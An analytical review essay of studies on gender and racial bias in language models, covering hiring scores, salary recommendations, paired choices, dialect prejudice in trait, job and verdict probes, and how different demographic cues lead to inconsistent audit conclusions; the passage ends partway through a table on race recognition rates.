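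In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of experts' reactions to the study, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School says the models reflect the labor market they learned from. Most electricians in that market are men, for example, and he says the models penalize whichever gender is in the minority in an occupation. He also thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. His explanation fits the pattern well, but the experiment showed only that the scores follow the gender makeup of each occupation, and did not trace them back to the training data.

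Carrasco Farré calls the differences small, but the effect of a 2.7% difference on careers depends on how close together the applicants' scores are. When the researchers simulated a first round of selection in the occupations with the fewest women, women's chance of getting through was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's. To see how a small shift can do this, suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points and that women score 2 points lower on average. A cutoff that lets through 20% of the men then lets through 14.9% of the women, about a quarter fewer.

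The Bocconi team recommends auditing each occupation separately, and Carrasco Farré agrees, but this needs far more data than auditing the average. With 60 résumés for each model and occupation, there are at most 30 for each gender. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference is at least 10 × √(2/30), or 2.6 points, which is larger than the 2-point gap in the example. Grouping similar occupations helps. Scoring the same résumé under both labels also helps, but it measures only the screening bias.

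### Pay when gender is stated or named

The models scored men and women almost equally on average, but they recommended lower salaries for women. When the applicant's gender was stated, they recommended on average 1.6% less for women than for comparable men, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations with an especially wide pay gap in the real labor market.

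These gaps are much smaller than the real one, but they could affect an applicant who takes the model's number as an objective estimate of what to ask for.

The researchers repeated the salary test with men's and women's names instead of a stated gender. In occupations with wide pay gaps, five of the six models still recommended lower salaries for women than for men, while GPT 5.4 recommended higher ones.

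If GPT 5.4 recommended less for women when gender was stated, as the models did on average, its failure to recognize some names can't explain the reversal, because unrecognized names only shrink a gap. The model must then be responding to something else about the names, or reacting differently when the text mentions gender outright. In that case, an auditor who tested GPT 5.4 with names would have reached the wrong conclusion about what it does when a user writes "I am a woman" and asks what salary to request. Still, five of the six models agreed in direction, which is more consistency than the race experiments on Claude 2.0 would suggest.

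### Asking for neutrality, or for a preference

Telling the models to be neutral about gender changed almost nothing. According to SMC España, instructions to favor women raised their scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation.

Even a much weaker preference for women would not have removed the bias. Women scored 2.7% lower than men in one group of occupations and 2.7% higher in another, so an instruction that raised women's scores by 2.7% everywhere would close the gap for electricians but double it to 5.4% for dental hygienists. The instruction would have to vary by occupation because the bias changes direction, and whoever wrote it would first need to know which gender the model favors in each one.

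Carrasco Farré says that many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias. Supplying more facts about the applicant worked somewhat better when the model wrote résumés, but the bias in scoring the finished résumés remained.

### Removing the gender field

The Bocconi team replaced a stated gender with a name. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute (a conservative US think tank), Rozado (2026) started with both and then removed the stated gender. This shows how much stating the gender adds when the model already has the name.

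In each trial, a model read documents about two people, a man and a woman, and chose one of them. Rozado used 20 models and 24 scenarios. Being chosen brought a benefit in half of the scenarios, such as a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant, and a harm in the other half, such as a layoff, an eviction or deportation. Because the two documents differed, each pair appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped the second time.

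| | Women chosen | Men chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable outcome, gender field and name | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| Favorable outcome, name only | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| Unfavorable outcome, gender field and name | 48.7% | 51.3% |

A model that went by the documents alone would choose the same document both times, and therefore one woman and one man. If a is the share of pairs in which the woman wins both times and b the share in which the man does, then

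share of women chosen = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

A share of 56.4% means that a exceeds b by 12.8 points, so on balance, being a woman decided the choice in roughly one pair in eight. When only the name indicated gender, the figure was about one in twelve.

Removing the gender field left about 64% of the preference (4.1 of 6.4 points above an even split). With around 24,000 decisions in each version, the standard error of each percentage is about 0.3 points if the decisions are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Misread names are also an unlikely explanation, since people recognized the gender of nearly all the men's and women's names in the Claude 2.0 experiment, and models probably do at least as well with ordinary first names. The models must have inferred gender in most cases and still favored women less when no field mentioned it, so an explicit label seems to have an effect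 beyond the information it provides.

Rozado ran a parallel experiment on ethnicity, using a field that listed the candidate as Black, white, Asian or Hispanic and common names from each group. Most individual models showed no significant difference. Across all models combined, white candidates were chosen slightly less often for favorable outcomes. The effect was tiny (a Cramér's V of 0.035, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one), and it disappeared when Rozado removed the field. For unfavorable outcomes, no model showed a significant difference.

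Names probably preserved the gender effect but not the ethnicity effect because they reveal gender far more reliably than ethnicity. Rozado chose names that are common in each group, and many names common among Black Americans are also common among white Americans. The ethnicity effect was also so small that shrinking by a third, as the gender effect did, could have made it undetectable. The experiment therefore gives no strong reason to think that names hide ethnicity from a model.

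### Why choosing someone to lay off is different

The preference for women was statistically significant in ten of the twelve favorable scenarios. The exceptions, emergency triage and the organ transplant, were both medical. The models chose men for layoffs and evictions 51.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 56% expected if they had a general preference for better outcomes for women. Only one unfavorable scenario showed a significant difference by itself, with models blaming men more often for conflicts in a relationship.

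One possible reason is that the models associate women with merit when deciding who deserves a benefit, but not when deciding who deserves a penalty. Another is that the unfavorable cases were easier. If two performance reviews make a layoff decision clear, a small preference won't change it. Rozado's results on candidate order support this second reason. Models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time in favorable scenarios, and this tendency was also much weaker or absent in unfavorable ones. Order has nothing to do with what women deserve, so something about the unfavorable scenarios probably made the models less open to irrelevant influences in general.

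Rozado could test this by using the same documents, such as evaluations of two managers, to ask the models whom to promote and whom to dismiss. If they still favored women for promotion and treated both genders alike for dismissal, the difficulty of the cases could not explain the difference.

### More often hired, offered less

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) compared two ways of conveying gender on 120 real résumés. In one version, each résumé had one of 25 common men's names or 25 common women's names. In the other, it had one of 25 gender-neutral names followed by "(he/him)", "(she/her)" or "(they/them)". A model answered one of three questions: how qualified the candidate is from 1 to 10, whether to hire the candidate, or what annual pay to offer someone it was already excited to hire. The study began as a master's thesis in 2024, and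 its seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, are several generations old.

Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and most models also rated them as more qualified. Yet five of the seven models, all but GPT-4 and Gemini, offered women less money. The widest gap in any one industry was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents.

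The women had better ratings, and the models answered each question without seeing their other answers, so the lower offers to women can't be explained by candidates having barely made the cut.

Pronouns had a stronger effect than names in both directions. Models rated women as more qualified especially when pronouns conveyed gender, and for Mistral and the smallest Llama, pay differences were about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. Making gender explicit increased the gender differences these models already showed on each question, rather than shifting them toward or away from women in general.

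The two versions use different lists of names, however, so the names' rarity or the class they suggest could explain part of the difference. Pronouns in brackets also convey more than gender, since many applicants never list them. In an earlier résumé experiment, Rozado found that adding them slightly helped candidates of either gender. This shared effect cancels out when Gerszberg and colleagues compare men with women, but it makes the pronoun version a poor substitute for a plain statement of gender.

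Neither asking the models to explain their answers nor reminding them to uphold the company's values of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" reliably reduced the differences. Asking for an explanation did make the models hire 15% to 40% fewer people. Gerszberg and colleagues measure bias as one minus the p-value of a test comparing genders. Because a p-value also depends on how many answers there are and how much they vary, a prompt that makes nearly every answer "no" could appear to reduce bias without making the model any fairer.

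### Do the three studies agree?

The studies asked different questions, so their headline results can't be compared directly. Separating the outcomes leaves few places where they overlap:

| Decision | *Automating Inequality?* | Rozado | Gerszberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or hiring one candidate | Near zero on average; women behind in male-dominated jobs and ahead in female-dominated ones | Not tested | Women ahead |
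| Choosing one of two people for a benefit | Not tested | Women ahead | Not tested |
| Choosing one of two people for a penalty | Not tested | Almost even | Not tested |
| Setting pay | Women 1.6% behind | Not tested | Women behind in five of seven models |

Both studies that tested pay found that models offered women less, although the studies used different résumés and models from different generations. This is the most consistent result of the three studies. An auditor who checks only who gets hired may therefore report a preference for women and miss that the same model offers them lower pay.

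The mix of occupations can't easily explain the disagreement on hiring. If the models in Gerszberg and colleagues' study hired a third of the men, hiring women 14.46% more often would be a gap of 4.8 percentage points. That is as large as the gap against women in the Bocconi team's most male-dominated jobs. If the gap in favor of women in the most female-dominated jobs was about the same size, nearly every résumé would have to come from such a job to produce an average that high. But the 120 résumés came from a wide range of industries, including construction.

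Other studies add to the doubt. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found a hiring advantage for women across 27 models and 177 occupations, a broader sample than the Bocconi team's. In Mexico, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) also found that the effect of gender depends on the job, but the model favored women for chief financial officer. That is hard to explain if the model simply reproduces the pattern of the labor market, where men hold most such posts.

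The age of the models doesn't fully explain the difference either. In late 2024, Elass and colleagues reported discrimination against women in the leading models of the time, while the thesis behind the study by Gerszberg and colleagues, also from 2024, found that models favored women. Differences in the résumés may explain more. Gerszberg and colleagues used identical résumés for men and women, whereas the Bocconi team's comparison can include the effect of résumés that a model wrote differently for each gender. This could lower women's scores in the Bocconi study but not in the other. Résumé differences can't fully explain the results, though, because the Bocconi team's models also changed their scores when only the gender label changed.

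The most likely reason the Bocconi team's results disagree with Rozado's is the task. Rozado's models had to choose between two people, while the Bocconi team's models scored applicants. In his earlier résumé experiment, Rozado found that the preference for women nearly vanished when the models rated each résumé alone. *Fragile preferences*, a study of how the order of options affects models, also found a modest preference for women in paired choices, with GPT-4o-mini choosing them 54.8% of the time. Rozado's models also favored women for board seats and venture capital, male-dominated fields where the Bocconi team's pattern would predict the opposite.

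## Race stated or conveyed by dialect

The wording of a text can signal race as well as gender. Many Black Americans use African American English (also called African American Vernacular English), a dialect with its own grammar, in which "she be drinking" means she usually drinks. A model that reads a tenant's messages or an applicant's social-media posts may respond to the dialect even if nobody has stated the writer's race.

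In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that language models linked African American English to strongly negative traits. Most of the same models described Black people favorably when the prompt stated their race. The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, none of them current: GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, all from 2019, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from 2022 and 2023.

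### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes to dialects with the matched guise technique, in which listeners judge recordings of speakers in two dialects. In 1999, Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh used a version of it in which the same speaker phoned landlords in Standard American English, African American English and Chicano English. In mostly white neighborhoods, the speaker got the most appointments with Standard American English.

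Matched guise probing applies the idea to text. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation starts "I am so happy". They put each text into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says '...' tends to be", and measured the probability that the model gave to next words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The prompts never mention race and the two texts have the same meaning, so a consistent difference in the probabilities has to come from the dialect.

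The association score of a word x is the average log ratio of its two probabilities over all n pairs:

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ ln [ P(x after the African American English text) / P(x after the standard text) ]

Here is an invented example with two pairs and the word "lazy":

| | Probability after African American English | Probability after standard English | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet 1 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.0 | +0.69 |
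| Tweet 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The score is the average, about 0.24, which means "lazy" is typically 1.26 times as likely after text in the dialect. For words this improbable, the score nearly equals a difference in log-odds, so it resembles the discrimination score for Claude 2.0.

The score is relative, so "suspicious" can score high even when the model is very unlikely to use the word to describe the writer. Its probability may have risen only from 0.01% to 0.02%.

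Hofmann and colleagues averaged over several wordings of the prompt. They also ran a second version of the experiment with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. This version controls for less because the tweets differ in topic as well as dialect, but real applicants' posts also differ in both ways.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans picked the words from a list that they thought best described various ethnic groups. For the stated version, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "white", as in "A person who is Black tends to be". These five adjectives had the highest scores in each version:

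| | Prompt states that the person is Black | Text is in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

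The words in the last column are more negative than those Americans chose for Black people in 1933, which included "musical" and "religious" as well as "lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid". For every model except GPT-2, the words for stated race are more positive than the words people chose in any of the studies, including one from 2012.

In the second experiment, the models completed a sentence with one of 84 occupations. The average score for association with the dialect was −0.046, meaning that a typical job was about 4.5% less likely after text in the dialect. The least associated jobs, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree, while cook, soldier and guard were among the most associated. Occupations with a score 0.1 higher had prestige ratings about 0.8 points lower on average on a nine-point scale, but the scores explained only a fifth of the variation in prestige.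 An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, shows that this relationship was weak and not significant for GPT-3.5, which strongly linked the dialect to jobs in music and entertainment.

The last experiments were imaginary trials. The prompt described a person accused of a crime and quoted a tweet as the defendant's statement, and the model chose between "convicted" and "acquitted". In another version, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between "life" and "death".

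| | Convicted, African American English | Convicted, standard English | Sentenced to death, African American English | Sentenced to death, standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tested models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The differences in conviction rates between dialects are more informative than the rates themselves. Hofmann and colleagues adjusted the probability of each verdict for how likely the verdict word was when the prompt contained no statement, so the overall conviction rate depends partly on that adjustment. The tweets were the only evidence and had nothing to do with any crime. The researchers left out other evidence on purpose to isolate the effect of dialect, but dialect might matter much less in a realistic case file.

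The direction of the gap varied by model version. The smaller RoBERTa and one of the smaller T5 models chose the death sentence less often for African American English. The size of the gap also depended on the content of the tweets. It was 8.5 points for convictions and 3.0 for death sentences when the tweets had matched meanings, compared with 2.7 for convictions and 8.5 for death sentences when the tweets were unrelated.

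The comparison with stated race covers only the adjectives. The job and trial experiments varied dialect alone, so they don't show that GPT-4 would have treated a defendant better if the prompt had called him Black. The experiment with Claude 2.0 measured decisions with stated race and found a preference for Black people, but it tested a different model on different questions.

### Larger models and human feedback

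Hofmann and colleagues then tested whether two common ways of improving models had reduced the prejudice, starting with making the models larger. They measured stereotype strength as the average score of the adjectives that people chose for Black Americans in 1933, minus the average score of the other adjectives on the list. Larger models predicted text in African American English better than smaller ones did. They showed weaker stereotypes when the prompt stated race, but stronger ones when the text used the dialect.

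In the largest size class, this comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of training on human feedback. Among the models whose probabilities the researchers could read, GPT-3.5 was the only one in that class and the only one trained on human feedback.

To study the effect of training on human feedback, they compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model without this training. Favorability in the table is the average rating of the top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

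| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorability, race stated | −0.22 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Favorability, dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 | No |
| Stereotype strength, race stated | 0.14 | −0.12 | Yes |
| Stereotype strength, dialect | 0.15 | 0.19 | No |

(The journal version prints the first number without its minus sign. The earlier version has −0.221, which fits the reported test statistic much better.)

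The gap in favorability between the two ways of conveying race more than doubled, from 0.9 to 2.1, almost entirely because the answers about stated race became more favorable. Hofmann and colleagues are referring to this wider gap when they say that human feedback makes the discrepancy worse. They also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger dialect prejudice, but this comparison doesn't support that, because neither measure for dialect changed significantly. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, which were released more than two years apart and may differ in more than human feedback.

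Hofmann and colleagues suggest this happens because developers know about open racism and so filter it out of the training text and correct it with feedback, whereas common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Feedback may even favor standard English. According to Haq and Saldías (2026) in *Dialect vs Demographics*, *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models, which score answers during this kind of training, often gave standard English higher scores.

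### Naming a dialect instead of a race

Research on German dialects contradicts the idea that models behave well whenever a group is explicit and badly when it is implicit. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, descriptions of two writers. In one version, they stated that one writer used a dialect such as Bavarian or Alemannic and the other used standard German. In the other version, they quoted a passage by each writer without naming the dialect. The passages came from Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, with standard German translations that a native speaker had checked.

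In the first of two tasks, the models assigned each of ten adjectives, such as "scholarly" or "illiterate", to one of the writers. In the second, they wrote a short profile of each writer and then recommended, for example, which writer should talk to an employer hiring psychiatrists and which to one hiring farmworkers. A score of 1 means every choice matched the stereotype of dialect speakers, −1 means every choice contradicted it, and 0 means the choices were evenly split.

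The bias was strong both when the prompt named the dialect and when it contained only the text. In the recommendations about education and jobs, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 when the prompt named the dialect, so about 96 or 97 of every 100 choices followed the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 with only the text. Where the two versions differed significantly, naming the dialect produced the larger bias in 70% of cases with adjectives and 88% with recommendations.

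The Wikipedia passages may have contributed to this difference. Someone who writes an encyclopedia article in Bavarian is probably educated, so the text contains evidence against the stereotype that the bare label lacks. The scores are also high partly because the models had to separate two writers with almost no other information about them.

Bui and colleagues also compared larger and smaller models from the same family, which avoids the problem with GPT-3.5. When the prompt quoted the passages, the larger model was more biased in 40 of the 42 comparisons that showed a significant difference. This supports Hofmann and colleagues' finding about model size.

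*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same American tweets to test three newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Tweets in African American English got worse ratings on nearly all the traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, labeling its dialect left the bias about the same overall but reduced it somewhat in two of the three models. When the models saw both versions of a tweet together, the labels increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's small GPT-4 model.

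Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' result, but the prompt in one experiment describes a person as Black, while the prompt in the other labels a tweet as being in a certain dialect. Developers have worked hard on how models talk about race, whereas Bui and colleagues note that dialect gets little attention in safety work. So models may respond favorably to the mention of race in particular, rather than to explicitness in general.

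### When the user states an identity

The person the model judges may also be its user. Haq and Saldías gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. One version of the request identified the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other didn't describe the user but was written in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English.

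The study measured quality by how closely the answer's meaning matched the original Wikipedia sentence, with a maximum score of 1. Answers matched slightly less well for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white, by 0.008. Compared with answers to standard English, answers to African American English matched less well by 0.003, and answers to Singlish matched better by 0.007. The tone of answers was slightly less negative for users who stated that they were Black or Singaporean than for white users, and slightly more negative when the request was in one of the dialects. One of the models also left the task incomplete more often when users stated an identity than when they signaled it.

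These differences are tiny, and similarity to a Wikipedia sentence is a rough measure of quality. A bigger problem is that each dialect appears in only one sentence, which the researchers wrote with a language model's help and reused for every topic. The one in African American English begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". Even with 2,219 topics, the researchers can't tell whether the models responded to the dialect or to this particular sentence. Studies that use only one name per group have the same problem, however many prompts they run.

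Still, the study measures a kind of outcome that the others don't. Stating an identity made the answers slightly worse but gentler in tone, so a researcher who measured only tone would have concluded that stating it helped.

### Does the dialect stand for race?

Hofmann and colleagues call their result covert racism. They argue that the models associate Black people with negative traits and that training has taught them to hide this when race is mentioned. This explanation requires the models to infer from the dialect that the writer is Black and judge the writer accordingly, but they could instead be reacting to something else about the text.

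Misread signals can't explain the contrast because, as with names, they can shrink a favorable effect but not make it unfavorable. So either mentioning race changes how the model answers, or the dialect conveys something besides race, or both.

The comparison group also changes between the two versions. When race is stated, "Black" is compared with "white". When dialect conveys race, the comparison is with Standard English, which doesn't mark a writer as white because people of every race use it, although *Rejected Dialects* notes that linguists also call it White Mainstream English. Dialect is also an imperfect signal that a writer is Black. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) points out that not all Black people use the dialect and not everyone who uses it is Black.

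Register, the level of formality, is a more serious problem. In the tweet about the bad dream, the translation also turns "cus" into "because". The spelling "cus" isn't specific to African American English, so a translation meant to change only the dialect would have kept it. If other translations were similarly made more formal, part of the measured effect is a response to casual writing rather than to dialect.

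Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, shows how much the perceived register can change. He asked 19 models, up to GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about short texts that he had written in both dialects. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in African American English:

| Question | Change in percentage points |
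|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 |

The largest changes by far are in professional tone and education. The models may have rated the writers as less hireable because their writing sounded less professional, not because of their race. Race alone would also not easily explain the lower ratings, since Törnberg found that the same models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names.

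Hofmann and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They measured stereotype strength, always relative to standard English, for several kinds of text that depart from the standard without being African American English:

| Material | African American English | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stories in several dialects | 0.029 | Appalachian English 0.015, Indian English 0.006 |
| Tweets | 0.097 | Standard tweets with random errors 0.048 |
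| Words for the near future | "finna" 0.070 | "fixin to" (Southern US) 0.033 |
| Verb forms | "she be drinking" 0.111 | "he am going" (an invented error) −0.005 |

African American English had the strongest effect every time. In the test of "finna", the standard version was "gonna", which is just as informal, so casual writing can't explain the result. The random errors made the tweets harder for the models to predict than the dialect did but evoked weaker stereotypes, so unfamiliar text isn't a full explanation either. Bui and colleagues ran a similar check in German and also found more bias against dialect than against text with errors, except on friendliness.

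But random errors and Appalachian English, whose speakers are mostly white, each produced half of the effect. Hofmann and colleagues note that Appalachian English shares some features of African American English and that some random errors resemble those features. They ran these checks only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, but the contrast between stated race and dialect was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where the cause remains untested.

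*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tried to separate race from prestige by adding two varieties of English from Nigeria. Nigerian Standard English is the language of schools and offices, while many people look down on Nigerian Pidgin as "broken English". Speakers of both are Nigerian, so a model that reacted only to Nigerian identity should treat them alike. Ten open models scored adjectives for a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate. The last two columns give the average association scores relative to Standard American English. Perplexity measures how badly the models predict the text.

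| Variety | Perplexity | Negative adjectives | Positive adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| African American English | 243 | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 195 | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| Nigerian Standard English | 46 | −0.17 | +0.05 |

The models linked Nigerian Standard English to fewer negative traits than even the American standard, which suggests that a dialect's prestige affects the traits they link to it. This result doesn't show that race has no effect, however, because the text may not have signaled that the writer was Nigerian. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and the low perplexity of the standard ones suggests that they read like ordinary formal English.

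Abdullah and Orji also report a correlation of 0.92 between perplexity and negative adjectives, which would suggest that models associate negative traits with people whose text is hard to predict. But the correlation is based on only the four rows of this table, too few for statistical significance, and the results for random errors in the earlier study are evidence against this explanation. The effects are also small. Changing a trivial detail, such as whether the person likes red or blue, moved the scores nearly as much as changing the dialect. For Nigerian Pidgin, opposites such as "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely, which a coherent stereotype would not produce.

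On this evidence, models respond to the grammar of African American English itself, not just to informality and errors. It is still unknown how much of that response depends on inferring that the writer is Black. An experiment could test this by presenting each text in both dialects, with a prompt that describes the writer as Black, as white or not at all. If the dialect penalty stayed the same for writers described as white, the models would be reacting mainly to the language; if it mostly disappeared, inferred race would be the better explanation.

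### Why the cause may not matter

One reply is that the effect harms people who write in African American English whatever its cause. An applicant whom a model rejects for sounding uneducated still loses the job, as they would if it rejected them for being Black. Hofmann and colleagues included unrelated tweets for a similar reason, because a test that removes every difference except grammar could underestimate the harm.

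The reply is strongest for the trials, where grammar and informality have no bearing on guilt, and weaker for some jobs. A publisher hiring a copy editor has reason to care about standard English, but no reason to conclude from an applicant's dialect that the applicant is lazy. Törnberg objects even to the lower ratings for professional tone, because African American English follows consistent rules and nothing in its grammar makes it less professional.

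The cause still matters legally. If a model infers race from dialect and acts on it, that resembles disparate treatment. If it penalizes informal writing by anyone, the dialect works as a proxy, and the question is whether there is disparate impact. The people harmed also differ from those in an audit with stated race, since they include speakers of the dialect who are not Black and exclude Black applicants who apply in standard English.

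The cause also affects which remedies could work. An instruction to ignore race might help if the model is inferring race, but probably not if it is reacting to grammar. Training a model to rate both versions of a text equally could work in either case. Kondapally and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, using its ratings of the standard tweets as the correct answers for both dialects. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the training narrowed the gap on about half the traits but widened it on others, including aggression and rudeness.

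## Four signals of the same group, compared on the same questions

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models the same questions while conveying the person's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. They conveyed gender in the same ways, except by dialect. They used 14.8 million prompts in total.

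This experiment varies the race or gender of the user asking for advice, so discrimination would mean giving some users worse advice than others.

### The questions and the signals

The questions concern health, salaries and legal rights. A user might describe two days of unexplained weight loss and ask whether to see a doctor, or describe a job offer and ask what salary to request. The model could answer only with "yes", "no" or a dollar amount. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) wrote the original questions for *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* so that the right answer would not depend on who was asking. Tonneau and colleagues varied the phrasing, jobs and cities to produce 14,440 questions.

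| How the prompt conveyed race | What the model saw | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A memory note with the user's first name, such as Tyrone | 50 names per race and gender from each of three published lists |
| Dialect | The question translated into African American English | One per question |
| Earlier conversation | A real chat between a model and an American user of that group, followed by the question | 50 chats per race and gender from each of two collections |
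| Statement | A memory note such as "User is a Black male" | 23 wordings across all groups |

A native speaker checked every translated phrase. The dialect has no White counterpart in this experiment, so its baseline is the original question in standard English. The three models tested were two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and a December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

### Shifts from a baseline

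Tonneau and colleagues first asked each question without any signal. The shift for a signal is the average answer with it minus the average answer without it. They then calculated how strongly the shifts for two signals correlate across questions. In this invented example, the percentages are the share of "yes" answers:

| | No signal | Black names | Stated as Black | Shift with names | Shift with statement |
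|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 50% | 55% | 60% | +5 | +10 |
| Question 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | −10 | −20 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 1, although the statement moves the answers twice as far. Correlation measures whether two signals move the same questions in the same direction, not how far they move them.

| Signals compared, same racial group | Average correlation of shifts |
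|---|---|
| Names from two different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from the two collections | 0.92 |
| Names and statements | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other signals | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other signals | 0.49 |

The kind of signal made much more difference than the race it conveyed. Shifts correlated at 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of signal, and at 0.66 between users of the same race with different kinds of signals.

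Part of this pattern probably has nothing to do with race. A shift includes the effect of everything the researchers added to the question. Names and statements both came in a memory note, and adding any note may change some answers. The earlier conversations made the prompts between four and seven times as long. The experiment didn't include a memory note or conversation without demographic content, so it can't show how much of the shift comes from the format.

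Noise in the baseline is a further problem. The researchers subtracted the same baseline from every signal, and for each question that baseline consisted of only three answers from each small model and one from GPT-5.2. Suppose that no signal had any effect. An average over 100 Black names would contain very little noise, so the shift for each name list would be almost exactly the baseline's error with its sign reversed. Any two name lists would then correlate almost perfectly. Dialect had only one version of each question, so its average would be as noisy as the baseline. If each of the two errors has variance σ², the correlation between the shifts for dialect and for names would be

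σ² / √(σ² × 2σ²) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The correlation of 0.99 between name lists is therefore weak evidence that models respond consistently to names. Tonneau and colleagues checked that the shifts vary enough between questions for a correlation to be meaningful, but a noisy baseline would also make them vary. The correlation of 0.49 for dialect is lower than noise alone would produce in this example, which suggests that dialect does change the answers to different questions.

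### Which group gets the better answer

For each signal, Tonneau and colleagues also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average outcome for White users. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 52.5% of Black users and 50% of White users get a "yes", the ratio is 1.05. Only the dialect ratio requires the baseline. All the ratios were between about 0.92 and 1.08. They were mostly close to 1 for names and conversations, and more often further from 1 for dialect and statements.

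Across three models and three kinds of advice, the race the model favored depended on the signal in eight of the nine combinations. The gender it favored also depended on the signal in eight of the nine. For example, when GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.02 across signals.

Many of these reversals are small. The researchers counted one whenever two ratios were on opposite sides of 1 and their margins of error did not overlap. The lack of overlap shows that the two signals had different effects, but one of the ratios may still be indistinguishable from 1. Llama's legal advice counts as a reversal even though its highest ratio rounds to 1.000. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the ratios ran from 0.999 to 1.018. On a $90,000 salary, that ranges from $90 less for Black users to about $1,600 more.

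An auditor would normally test only one signal. To estimate how often that would mislead, Tonneau and colleagues took the verdict that most signals supported in each combination and counted how many individual signals disagreed with it. For race, 32.4% disagreed (23 of 71), and for gender, 22.6% did (14 of 62). They describe these as audits that would misstate the direction of the difference, but "no difference" was also a possible verdict, so a signal that showed none where most others showed a small one also counted as disagreeing. The share of signals that pointed in the opposite direction may therefore be lower.

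The majority result isn't necessarily right. Three of the seven or eight signals in most of the votes were name lists, which behave almost identically, and this helps explain why results for names rarely differed from the majority. Results for dialect differed from it in six of the nine combinations for race. A user who writes in African American English is affected by how the model responds to that dialect, whatever most other signals show. Tonneau and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the result for each signal separately.

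### How often the models recognized race

Tonneau and colleagues also showed the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the recognition rate for prompts that signaled or stated that the user was Black:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
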